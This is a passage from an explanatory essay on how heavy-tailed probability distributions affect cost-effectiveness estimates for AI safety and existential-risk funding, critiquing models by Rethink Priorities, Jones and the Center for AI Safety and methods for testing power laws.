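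Bates accepted that most work that was cost-effective before his essay would remain so. His stronger point is that research into the level of risk could be worth a lot. If the risk is probably below 3% but might be above 50%, a society would want very different policies depending on which is true. The mean risk alone doesn't show how valuable that research could be.

### The share of the risk that money removes

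The share of risk removed cannot exceed 100%, but that limit is too far above most estimates to constrain the mean much. In the worked grant, the 90% interval runs from one in 10 million to one in 10,000. Values above the 95th percentile could in principle add as much as 5 percentage points to the mean share, which is about 1,700 times the log-normal's mean of 0.0029%.

Expert judgements in the study of 24 risks suggest a slightly lower limit. According to IDM, the experts expected cost-effective countermeasures to reduce every risk but leave all 24 above 5%. If a risk started at 10%, society's whole effort would remove less than half of it, and a single grant pays for only a small part of that effort.

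Direct evidence would help most, but there is almost none. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger AI, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the monthly chance of catastrophe by e^(−S). It therefore removes a share of the danger equal to 1 − e^(−S), which stays below 1 however productive the research is. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the remaining danger.

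The conclusion of Gan's numerical scenario depends heavily on the productivity of safety research, which has not been measured. The most advanced AI would be about 57 times as dangerous each month as the regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, this would take 17.2 months if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, and the deadline is 30 months. If the true productivity is below 57% of the assumed one, the regulator cannot keep both the danger limit and the deadline. Gan fitted the assumed productivity to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Overestimating it by a factor of two would reverse the conclusion, and the plausible range for a grant's effect can span a factor of 1,000.

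### Problems of unknown difficulty

A modeller can also approach the same unknown by asking how hard the problem is. Owen Cotton-Barratt did this in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre in Oxford. He assumes that a problem has a difficulty, D, and that people solve it once they have spent D on it but get nothing before then. His examples include fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved question about prime numbers. He argues that we don't know even the order of magnitude of D for such problems, and suggests that this might mean having no more than 30% confidence that D lies in any given range from X to 10X.

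Someone with beliefs that vague has a probability curve that is wide and fairly smooth on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt proposes treating it as flat between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y. This is a log-uniform distribution, and it gives

chance of success by the time total spending reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Every doubling of total spending therefore has the same chance of success. If people have already spent z and failed, difficulties below z are ruled out, and the chance of success from the next dollar is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)).

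For example, suppose people have spent $1 billion on a problem without solving it, and the highest plausible difficulty is $10 trillion. The next $10 million then has about a 0.11% chance of solving it. If the highest plausible difficulty were 100 times greater, the chance would fall by only a third, to 0.07%. In contrast, raising the power law's cap 100-fold multiplied its mean by about 14 when its interval was 1 to 1,000.

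The results are steadier here because a heavy tail in difficulty (D) doesn't produce enormous benefits. It means that the problem may be extremely hard, which lowers the expected benefit of a grant but can't take it below zero. Enormous benefits would come from problems that turn out to be very cheap to solve, and $1 billion spent without success rules those out. Past spending therefore justifies a cap, provided that the money went to the same problem and people would have recognised a solution. The second condition may not hold for AI safety, where researchers could wrongly believe that a method works or overlook one that does.

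Cotton-Barratt also considers complete ignorance, in which a person has no idea of the scale of D. The form of that person's beliefs should not change when the units change from dollars to thousands of dollars, and only a power law has this property. After z dollars have been spent without success, the beliefs follow a Pareto distribution, and the chance of success per dollar is α/z. In the example above, α = 0.11 would give the same answer as the log-uniform. The argument does not determine α, so he suggests estimating it from solved problems. A commenter on *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asks why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution, and whether any set of solved problems shows it. A Pareto distribution also implies that enough money will certainly solve the problem, but some problems are impossible.

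Cotton-Barratt accepts that the flat approximation fails when people know more. If a slow, repetitive method would certainly solve a problem for $100,000, the difficulty can't be higher than that, and much of the probability may be at that figure. In a follow-up essay on whole research fields, he expects total benefits to grow roughly with the logarithm of spending. On that assumption, $10 million does about ten times as much good in a field with $100 million of past spending as in one with $1 billion. A modeller who applies an effectiveness figure from a field's early years to today's grants will overstate their benefits.

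Beliefs about difficulty can also have two peaks. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers the possibility that an excellent future for humanity is either nearly guaranteed or nearly impossible. Suppose an effort multiplies the odds of success by 1.1. If the chance of success is 50%, the effort raises it by 2.4 percentage points. If the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is still 50%, but the effort raises it by only about 0.1 percentage points. Forethought concludes that this is a real but modest reason to expect less from such work. The same arithmetic would apply to a catastrophe that was either almost certain or almost impossible.

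### Differences between researchers

Much AI safety funding pays researchers, so differences in their output are another reason the effect of a grant can vary widely. In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists. He found that the number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², and that about 60% had published only one. The number with at least n papers therefore falls roughly as 1/n, a power law with a tail exponent near 1, the borderline for an infinite mean.

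A career is finite, though, and at the borderline a cap works well. If nobody can publish more than 100 papers, Lotka's rule gives a mean of 3.2 papers per author. If the limit is 1,000, the mean is 4.6, so a tenfold error in the cap changes the mean by less than half.

William Shockley studied research laboratories in 1957 and found that output looked closer to a log-normal distribution. He suggested that publishing a paper depends on several abilities that multiply together, such as finding a good problem, recognising a useful result and knowing when to stop. With eight such abilities, a researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at each would publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8).

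Both men counted papers, but the number of papers a researcher writes may not track how much risk the work removes. One safety paper might change how every company trains its AI while another has no effect, so results could be much more unequal than output. A funder also can't credit a grant with all of a star researcher's work, because someone else would often have paid for it. A grant to a new researcher buys only a chance of finding a star.

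### Where heavy tails come from

Heavy tails often arise when many factors are multiplied together, as in Shockley's explanation. The product tends towards a log-normal distribution, so its mean stays finite however many factors the modeller adds.

Growth that feeds on itself can give a power law, and so an infinite mean. Suppose a training programme's graduates go on to train others, so that the number of people it has influenced grows at a rate g, and each year there is a constant chance, at rate r, that the growth stops for good. The growth period T then has an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. But the final size is e^(gT), and

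chance that e^(gT) exceeds x = chance that T exceeds ln(x)/g = x^(−r/g)

This is a power law with α = r/g. If the programme grows by 10% a year and the yearly chance of stopping is 20%, α is 2 and the mean is finite. If both are 10%, α is 1 and the mean is infinite. A real programme would run out of possible recruits, so the model should include that limit. Without it, a small change in the growth rate can change the expected benefit from modest to infinite.

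A thin-tailed quantity can also become heavy-tailed when its scale is uncertain. If the extinction risk is known to be 0.1% a year, humanity's survival time is exponential with a mean of 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving more than 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. If the yearly risk is instead uncertain, with an exponential distribution whose mean is 0.1%, the chance of surviving more than t years is 1 ÷ (1 + t/1,000), which is about 9% for 10,000 years. This is a power-law tail with α = 1. The mean survival time is now infinite, even though the average yearly risk is the same, because the yearly risk might be tiny.

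Observed events can thin such a tail. In this model, each one raises α by 1, because we can better estimate how frequent events are after seeing them repeatedly. A period with no event lowers the estimated risk but leaves α unchanged. Humanity has never observed its own extinction, so α for extinction risk stays at the value set by the modeller's initial belief. Martin Weitzman's theorem about climate catastrophes depends on a similar ignorance of scale.

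### The value at stake

If only people now alive count, the value at stake has a limit. A catastrophe can kill at most eight billion people, and if they have 40 years left on average, it can destroy about 320 billion life-years. The average might be 30 or 50 years instead, but no reasonable choice of distribution changes the total by a factor of ten.

Including a few more generations doesn't change this much. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* summarises a simple model that includes no generations beyond those. In that model, plausible work against existential risk is likely to be no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health charities.

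The limit almost disappears when a modeller counts everyone who might ever live. The value then depends on how long humanity lasts and how much it grows. With a constant population P and a constant yearly extinction risk r, the mean survival time is 1/r years, so the expected number of future life-years is P/r. Dividing r by ten therefore makes the future ten times as valuable.

Settlement in space, which Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model also allows for, makes the value far more sensitive to the risk. Suppose people spread out from Earth in every direction at a constant speed v, and the settled region holds ρ people per unit of volume. After t years, the region is a sphere of radius vt, and its population is (4/3)πρv³t³. Adding up the population over every year until extinction at time T gives

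total life-years = (π/3)ρv³T⁴

The total grows as T⁴ because the volume grows as the cube of time and the total is summed over the years. With a constant yearly risk r, the mean of T⁴ is 24/r⁴, so the expected total is 8πρv³/r⁴. A yearly risk ten times lower therefore multiplies the expected total by 10,000. Each column of the table is scaled so that the value at a 1% yearly risk is 1.

| Yearly extinction risk | Mean survival time | Expected life-years, constant population | Expected life-years, settlement at constant speed |
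|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 100 | 100 million |

The total is heavy-tailed even when the modeller knows r exactly, because the chance that T⁴ exceeds x is e^(−r × x^(1/4)), which falls more slowly than any exponential. The total's mean is still finite. Uncertainty about r is a much bigger problem. If the yearly risk is log-normal with a 90% interval of 0.01% to 1%, the mean value of the future is 2.7 times its median with a constant population, and about 6.4 million times its median with settlement.

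A bounded distribution for r can still give the value of the future a heavy tail, because the formula divides by r. Suppose a modeller thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be anything from zero to 1%. The expected value of the future is then infinite, even with a constant population, because this uniform distribution gives too much probability to risks very close to zero. With settlement, the value has a power-law tail with α = 1/4, heavier than any in the worked grant.

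Physical limits eventually stop the growth, because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. Growth would also slow within the Milky Way, because its stars form a thin disc. Once settlers had filled the disc's thickness, the population would grow as the square of time and the total as the cube, so a tenfold fall in risk would be worth 1,000 times as much instead of 10,000. These limits make the expected value finite, but a model capped by them still gives a total many orders of magnitude above eight billion lives.

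A very high value for the future also requires the risk to be temporary. Suppose the population P and the yearly risk r are constant, and a programme removes the whole risk for one year. It saves a future worth P/r with probability r, so it gains r × P/r = P, or one year of life for each person in the population, whether r is 0.01% or 10%. A higher risk makes the programme more likely to prevent a catastrophe but shortens the future that it saves. A model that multiplies a high risk today by a long future therefore assumes that the risk will later fall sharply, which Rethink Priorities calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. Rethink Priorities finds that reducing the risk has astronomical value only under a few assumptions, and that there are good reasons to doubt them.

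### Work that backfires

All the distributions used so far for the share removed have only positive values, which rules out the possibility that a grant does harm. AI safety work could do harm in several ways. Research meant to make AI controllable may also make it more useful and speed up its development. Bates gives the example of people delaying AI out of caution and then dying in a pandemic that AI could have helped cure.

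Gan separates the danger of training each stronger AI from the danger of having a given AI in use, which builds up month by month. Slowing development leaves the first danger unchanged, since companies still take the same steps, and increases the second, since each AI stays in use for longer. A grant that persuaded a government to slow AI development would therefore raise the total risk in his model unless the extra time produced enough safety research.

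A modeller can account for possible harm by giving the grant some chance of a negative effect. In the log-normal version of the worked grant, there might be a 20% chance that the grant increases the risk, by an amount with the same distribution as the benefit. The expected share of the risk removed then falls by 40%, because the lost benefits and the new harms each take away a fifth, and the cost per life rises from $466 to about $777. If the chance of harm is only 10% but the harms are ten times the size of the benefits, the expected effect is negative.

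The possible harm from a grant is also larger than the possible benefit. If the probability of catastrophe is 5%, a grant can lower it by at most five percentage points but could raise it by as many as 95. As shares of the original risk, these limits are 100% and 1,900%. The difference matters little if benefits and harms are both log-normal with the worked grant's interval, since neither distribution gets near its limit, but it matters a great deal if both follow the worked grant's power law. If the modeller then discards draws beyond the two limits, the average harm is about 5.4 times the average benefit, so a 16% chance of backfiring is enough to bring the expected effect to zero.

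Without caps, a model with two such power laws has no expected value, because the mean benefit and the mean harm are both infinite and their difference is undefined. In a simulation, a single extreme draw can turn the average from strongly positive to strongly negative. A heavy-tailed value at stake makes these jumps larger because it multiplies both the benefit and the harm.

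## Which distributions do published models use, and how far do their results depend on them?

Published models use very different distributions, and only some of their results depend heavily on that choice. Rethink Priorities lets users of its cross-cause model choose the shape of each input's distribution, and its estimates for existential risk work depend mostly on extreme values. Jones uses a uniform distribution for every input he varies, so none of them has a heavy tail. The Center for AI Safety's models of training programmes rely mainly on fixed weights, such as how much more useful one research topic is than another. For Jones and the Center, other modelling choices affect the results more than the shapes of the distributions do.

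### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities released its model in 2023 as a web tool for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The tool measures every project's effect in the equivalent of years of healthy human life per $1,000 spent. For existential risk, users enter their beliefs about how much a project lowers the yearly risk, how likely it is to backfire, how the risk will change over the coming millennia and how fast people will settle space. In the model, a project changes the risk for only a few decades, so most of its value comes from making humanity more likely to get through that period safely.

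Users choose a distribution for each input from a list and set its limits and an interval, or they accept the defaults. The software independently draws 150,000 values for each input. It also simulates random events, such as whether a catastrophe happens and whether the project prevents or causes one. In most draws, the project makes no difference. In a few, it saves a civilisation that goes on to settle the galaxy, and in a few others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

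By default, the tool stops counting after 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. These limits remove much of the uncertainty about later centuries. With a constant population and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, humanity's expected future is about 100 years with or without the cut-off. If the yearly risk is 0.01%, the expected future is 10,000 years without the cut-off but only 952 years with it. The cut-off therefore reduces the difference between the expected futures at the two risk levels from 100-fold to less than tenfold.

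Users can extend the period. When Rethink Priorities did so, work on existential risk had a far higher expected value than anything else in the model, but 150,000 draws were too few to estimate that value. The average swung between positive and negative and settled only after billions of draws.

For example, suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing it, and every possible future is equally valuable. The project is worth funding because it is twice as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it. But a simulation with 150,000 draws will contain, on average, only 1.5 draws in which the project prevents extinction and 0.75 in which it causes it. The estimated value will be negative in about 19% of such simulations and exactly zero in another 26%.

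Including space settlement makes the estimate even noisier. In the constant-speed example from the previous section, the value of the future rises with the fourth power of humanity's survival time, so a few long futures make up most of the total. The table shows how many draws the modeller needs to reduce the typical error in the project's expected value to 10%, assuming the yearly extinction risk is known.

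| Value of the future | How the simulation treats rescues and disasters | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Draws them at random | 60 million |
| Settlement at constant speed | Draws them at random | 4.2 billion |
| Settlement at constant speed | Multiplies by their probabilities | 6,900 |

In the last row, the computer multiplies the value of each simulated future by the project's net chance of saving it, 1 in 200,000, instead of drawing rescues and disasters at random. This gives the same expected value with about 600,000 times fewer draws. Much of the variation in such a model's results can therefore come from how the simulation handles rare events, and a modeller who wants only the mean can avoid it. Rethink Priorities draws the events because it also wants to show how often a project achieves nothing, which matters to cautious donors.

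A commenter on *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* asks why the model needs simulation at all. The commenter sketches cost-effectiveness as a log-normal input times a normal input, divided by a beta-distributed input, and suggests calculating the answer exactly. This would work for the mean if the inputs are independent, and it would also show that the mean can be infinite. If the beta distribution has parameters e and f, the mean of 1 divided by that input is (e + f − 1) ÷ (e − 1) when e is above 1, and infinite otherwise. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 is a beta distribution with e = f = 1, so dividing by it gives an infinite mean, which a user could miss in a simulation.

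### Limits and correlations in the cross-cause model

A more exact calculation wouldn't help a user who doesn't know where a distribution should end. Rethink Priorities warns that people who are truly ignorant about an input often have to set its limits arbitrarily, and that the resulting distribution can give them false confidence. Even for fairly ordinary short-term projects, some values too rare and extreme to fit on its charts accounted for a large share of the expected value.

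For existential risk, the two most important inputs were the time until humanity dies out and the speed at which it spreads through space. Other inputs, such as the value of an individual life, made little difference. If a user gives fast settlement any chance at all, existential risk work has an extremely high expected value, almost regardless of how small that chance is.

The expected value of the future can depend heavily on the lower limit chosen for the yearly extinction risk. Suppose a user gives this risk a log-uniform distribution between 0.01% and 1%, then decides that it could be as low as 0.001%. The change multiplies the expected value by 6.7 if the population is constant, and by about 6,700 if settlement expands at a constant speed. There is no record of millennia with advanced technology to help the user choose between the two limits.

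Drawing the inputs independently is another weakness. Rethink Priorities points out that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly, the expected value of existential risk work could be massively negative. In the invented project, suppose one world in ten contains nearly all the future value. If the chance of causing extinction is 3 in 200,000 in that world and about 1 in 257,000 in the others, the average is still 1 in 200,000. But the project is now more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it in the world that contains most of the value, so its expected effect is negative. Changing the shape of a single input could not reveal this. Rethink Priorities did not have a particular correlation in mind that it thought decisive, and regarded the independent version as perhaps the best available.

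### How Rethink Priorities' newer model treats the far future

Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund on 20 May that pools donations and divides them among other charitable funds. It uses a newer cross-cause model to decide the split. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model first estimates a distribution of cost-effectiveness for each fund, using thousands to millions of simulations. It then scores these distributions according to several "worldviews", each of which combines moral views with beliefs about the future and an attitude to risk.

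The main change for existential risk is how the model handles time. The 2023 tool had a single cut-off date, which users could change. The newer model splits a fund's effects into six periods, from the next few years to everything beyond 500 years. Under each worldview, each period has weights between 0 and 1 to account for effects that fade and for uncertainty about whether distant effects are good or bad. Under some worldviews, effects after roughly 100 years get no weight.

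A reader of the launch post asked whether the results would be very sensitive to the weight given to the last period. Rethink Priorities confirmed that they can be, because most of the expected benefit of preventing an existential catastrophe lies in the distant future. With a constant population and a yearly extinction risk of 0.01%, for example, humanity's expected future includes 488 years in the first 500 and 9,512 after that. Raising the last period's weight from zero to 5% would therefore almost double the score of a project that prevented extinction.

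Rethink Priorities reduces this dependence by using 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight. Whether that is enough depends on how the model combines them. One enormous score can outweigh all the others if the model averages the worldviews' scores, but it does not automatically determine the whole budget if the model simulates bargaining between worldviews. The model combines the worldviews in six ways and averages the resulting budgets, weighted by Rethink Priorities' confidence in each method.

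The newer model also limits how far an extreme estimate can affect spending. It allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's cost-effectiveness each time it receives money. Even a fund with an extremely high initial score can therefore reach a point where more money would do little good. The 2023 tool had no such limit because it gave an estimate for each project but didn't divide a budget.

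Some worldviews also discount the best 2.5% of a fund's simulated results. Rethink Priorities says this threshold is a judgement call and a different one would have changed the results. For a log-normal with a 90% interval of 1 to 1,000, the top 2.5% of values contribute 56% of the mean. For the invented project, with its 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, the top 2.5% contribute the entire benefit.

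Inputs without heavy tails can also change how a model allocates money. According to Rethink Priorities, small changes in how users divide total extinction risk among AI, biological weapons and nuclear weapons can shift a large part of the budget. These shares can't exceed 100%, but no data determine them. At the launch, Rethink Priorities was still preparing a fuller analysis of how the results depend on the inputs.

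### Jones's uniform distributions

Jones asks what share of its income a country should spend each year on reducing a single AI extinction risk that arrives after several years. He draws five inputs to his simulations from uniform distributions.

| Input | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 0% | 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 0% | 100% |
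| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0% | 99% |
| Value of a life | $5 million | $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 5 | 20 |

For each of ten million draws, Jones calculates the best share of GDP to spend. He then repeats the calculation with a higher maximum risk. In another version, he adds one future generation the size of the present population and values each of its lives at twice that of a person alive now.

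| Version | Average of the best shares | Draws in which spending nothing is best | Draws in which at least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Maximum risk of 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |
| One future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar removes less than a dollar's worth of risk. A uniform distribution that starts at zero produces many such cases, because it often gives very low values for the risk or for the effectiveness of spending.

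Jones's formula shows which distributions matter. Let R be the risk without spending, φ the share that spending can remove, ξ the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, and V the value of a life, adjusted for the delay. If a country spends a share s of its GDP each year for T years, then

expected benefit = R × φ × V × [1 − (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

For example, spending 10% of GDP for ten years adds up to one year's GDP, so Ts = 1 and the last factor is ξ.

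Now suppose that the country has to choose s before it learns any of these values, that T is known, and that the inputs are independent. Averaging the formula gives

mean R × mean φ × mean V × [1 − mean of (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

The formula is linear in the risk, the removable share and the value of a life, so these three affect the decision only through their means, as in the basic chain. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, appears in a power, so its whole distribution matters.

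Jones gets 8.1% by finding the best share separately for each draw, as if the country already knew every input, and averaging the results. A country that has to choose one share in advance should maximise the average benefit instead. With T fixed at ten years and the other inputs distributed as Jones has them, his formulas give 11.9% of GDP. If T is also uncertain, the best share is about 10.6%. His 15.8% figure uses only the central values of the inputs, so it doesn't account for uncertainty.

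A different distribution could change Jones's result even if it had the same 90% interval. His uniform distribution for the risk has a 90% interval of 0.1% to 1.9% and a mean of 1%. A log-normal with the same interval has a mean of 0.65%, which would lower the best share from 11.9% to about 8.3%. A power law with that interval has a mean of 0.76% if the modeller sets values above 100% to 100%. Changing the shape thus changes the mean risk by a factor of about 1.5 at most, while using Jones's alternative maximum of 10% changes it by a factor of five.

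### A problem with Jones's cost calculation

A bigger problem with the cost side of Jones's calculation is that his recommended spending exceeds the benefit he estimates. At his central values, removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet he recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP, to remove two-thirds of it.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of Jones's paper. He counts all ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when he compares the cost with the value of a life, which he measures in years of consumption. Counting all ten years in both calculations makes the first dollar of spending worth about 42 cents at his central values, so the best amount to spend is zero.

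A simpler check gives the same answer. Half of the 1% risk is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, this reduction is worth $25,000 per person, which is less than the roughly $85,000 per person it would cost.

Larger risks would still justify spending. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend for three distributions of ξ, all with a mean of 0.495, when the risk arrives after ten years. The last column includes the full cost and uses a mean risk of 5%, as in Jones's higher-risk version.

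| Effectiveness of spending (ξ) | Jones's cost, mean risk 1% | Full cost, mean risk 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.495 | 15.9% | 8.2% |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.99 | 11.9% | 6.4% |
| Equally likely to be 0 or 0.99 | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The best share of GDP to spend falls as the uncertainty about ξ grows. If spending either achieves nothing or removes nearly all of the removable risk, a moderate amount is enough if it works, and any more is wasted either way. The shape of the distribution changes the best share by only a factor of about two or three. Correcting the cost matters much more, because it can reduce the best share from a large fraction of GDP to zero.

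In the book-chapter version of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. The unit problem undermines that conclusion for a 1% risk if only present people count, but it would be more plausible for someone who accepted the much higher risks that many AI researchers report.

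*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* infers from Jones's results that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world did in 2024. A commenter objects that Jones never compares AI safety with charities that save lives for about $5,000 each. The post's author replies that Jones wants to persuade policymakers, so he uses the value they usually place on a life and counts only Americans over the next 20 years.

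That explains Jones's choice of benchmark, but even a government that cares only about its own citizens can save their lives in several ways. At his central values, spending one year's GDP on AI safety would cost $34 million per expected life saved. Many safety rules that pass the $10 million test would save lives for less.

### Models of training programmes

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, commissioned models that estimate how many quality-adjusted research years a programme produces, rather than the value of the future. A quality-adjusted research year is a year of work on adversarial robustness, done now by an average research scientist at peak productivity. Adversarial robustness means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

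For each participant, the modellers multiply the following quantities together and add up the results over a career:

hours of research × type of researcher × ability × relevance of the topic × productivity × discount for later work × chance of staying in AI

They do this with and without the programme, then multiply the difference by the number of participants. The last column of the table gives the results per $1 million, and the second-to-last column leaves out the last three factors in the formula.

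| Programme | Cost | Research years per $1 million before the last three factors | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9 million | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in AI systems | $65,000 | 5,500 | 390 |
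| Workshop at a research conference | $110,000 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Social event at a research conference | $5,200 | 394,000 | 29,000 |

Heavy-tailed distributions don't explain why the best result is more than 6,000 times the worst. The modellers use gamma distributions, whose tails fall roughly as fast as an exponential's, for both staff hours and the number of people at the social event. They choose the parameters for staff hours to produce a stated mean. The shapes of these distributions have little effect on the expected result.

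The fixed weights have a large effect on the results. A professor counts as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. Compared with research on adversarial robustness, the modellers treat research on hidden flaws, known as trojans, as ten times as relevant and research on making AI averse to seeking power as 100 times as relevant. Moving a prize competition from trojans to power aversion therefore raises its estimated benefit about tenfold. The modellers acknowledge that two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's final impact more than a thousandfold.

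Such disagreement could justify a wide distribution for relevance, which would raise the estimates. If a weight of 10 is the median of a log-normal with a 90% interval of 1 to 100, the mean is 26.6. Readers can't tell whether the single weights are meant as means or as typical values, so they can't see this dependence on shape.

Small effects on many people also need scrutiny. The social event's estimate amounts to about half a research year per attendee, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A reader of the code found that surprising, and also noticed that one calculation used 400 attendees while the gamma distribution had a mean of about 312. Fixing this would change the estimate by less than 30%, whereas someone who thought that a social event hardly ever changes anyone's research could reduce it a hundredfold.

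The discount for later research affects programmes differently. The modellers value research 20% less for each year it is delayed, because early work can shape a young field. Someone who thought research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because researchers can study more advanced AI, would value work done in eight years' time about 26 times as highly as the modellers do.

In the table, the last three factors divide the results for the prize, workshop and social event by about 14 each, so the order of these three events for professionals stays the same. They divide the student group's result by 20 and the Atlas Fellowship's by 72, because students do most of their research much later. The discount can therefore determine whether a funder should prefer students to professionals.

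### Why some results are more stable than others

A result can be numerically stable and still be wrong. With ten million draws, the sampling error in Jones's 8.1% is below a hundredth of a percentage point, because the best share of GDP always lies between 0% and 100%. More draws would not fix his calculation of the cost or show what a country should do when it has to choose in advance. In the cross-cause model, by contrast, 150,000 draws may get the sign of an expected value wrong even when that value is finite and correctly defined.

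A model with bounded inputs can also give unstable results. The yearly extinction risk in the cross-cause model is bounded, but a value near zero makes the future enormously long. Jones's inputs are bounded too, but his formula never turns a small input into an enormous benefit. A modeller therefore can't rely on the name of the distribution and has to check what the formula does near both ends of each input's range.

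The effect of a heavy tail also depends on what the funder is comparing. Suppose one AI safety grant removes half a basis point of extinction risk and another, at the same cost, removes two. If both reduce the same risk at the same time, the second is four times as good whether the future lasts 100 years or a billion, because the value of the future multiplies both benefits and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when the funder compares either grant with malaria nets, so a heavy tail in the value of the future causes the most trouble in models that cover several causes.

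## Can data show whether cost-effectiveness follows a log-normal or a power law?

Existing data can't show whether cost-effectiveness follows a log-normal or a power law. Estimates for health programmes span several orders of magnitude, enough to rule out a bell curve, but both distributions fit them well. Telling the two apart usually takes thousands of very large values, but the main test on health programmes used only 93 estimates in total. For AI safety, nobody has measured any grant's effect on the chance of catastrophe.

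### Why the two shapes look alike

Analysts often look for a power law by plotting the data with logarithmic scales on both axes. The density of a power law is then a straight line. The density of a log-normal is a curve, and its slope at x is

−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²

The slope gets steeper by 2.3/σ² each time x grows tenfold. The increase is 2.3 when σ is 1, which is easy to see on a chart, but only 0.5 when σ is 2.1. The wide distributions that cause the most trouble in cost-effectiveness models are therefore the hardest to tell from power laws.

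The table compares the log-normal whose 90% interval is 1 to 1,000 with a power-law tail that starts at 1,000 and has an α of 1.1.

| Value | Chance that the log-normal exceeds it | Chance that the power law exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 92 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 540 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 500,000 |

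A dataset of 100 projects would contain about one value above 4,000 under either a log-normal or a power law. The probabilities of a value above 10 million differ by a factor of about 2,400 between the two distributions.

SoGive's research proposal *Unravelling the Mystery of Distributions of Impact* makes a similar comparison. SoGive generated data from a power law up to the 99th percentile, fitted a log-normal to them and extended both curves. The power law's value was 189 times the log-normal's at the 99.9th percentile and almost 11,000 times at the 99.999th. These factors depend heavily on the exponent. With α = 1.11, the estimate for health programmes discussed below, the factor at the 99.9th percentile is only about 18 if the log-normal matches the mean and standard deviation of the data's logarithms.

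Data rarely reach the tail, so SoGive hopes that theory can help. Besides the usual arguments from multiplied factors and from scale, it considers choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond a set of stated facts. The result depends on which facts the analyst states: fixing a minimum value and the average logarithm gives a power law, while fixing the logarithm's average and variance gives a log-normal.

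### How to test for a power law

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a procedure that many fields now use. The paper's exponent describes the density and is 1 higher than the tail exponent α, so the exponents below are the paper's values minus 1.

Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the analyst has to choose a value, x_min, where the tail starts. Setting x_min too low includes values that don't follow the power law, which distorts the exponent, while setting it too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible x_min, fit a power law to everything above it, and measure the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the actual one. They then choose the x_min that makes this gap, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, smallest. In their simulations, this method worked well when the tail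 had about 1,000 or more observations.

**Fit the exponent by maximum likelihood.** This means finding the α that makes the observed values most probable. For n values above x_min, the answer is

α = n ÷ [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

and its standard error is about α/√n. Suppose that the tail starts at 10 and contains the values 12, 15, 20, 40 and 200. The logarithms add up to 5.66, so α is 5 ÷ 5.66, or 0.88, with a standard error of 0.39. Five values can't show whether α is above 1, so they can't show whether the mean is finite.

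Fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic scales is much less reliable than maximum likelihood. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values with a true α of 1.5. The straight-line fits gave estimates between about 0.2 and 0.5, while maximum likelihood came within about 0.01 of the true value. An analyst who trusted the straight-line fits would have concluded that a finite mean was infinite, and the usual error formulas did not reveal the problem. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also finds that straight-line fits can be badly wrong.

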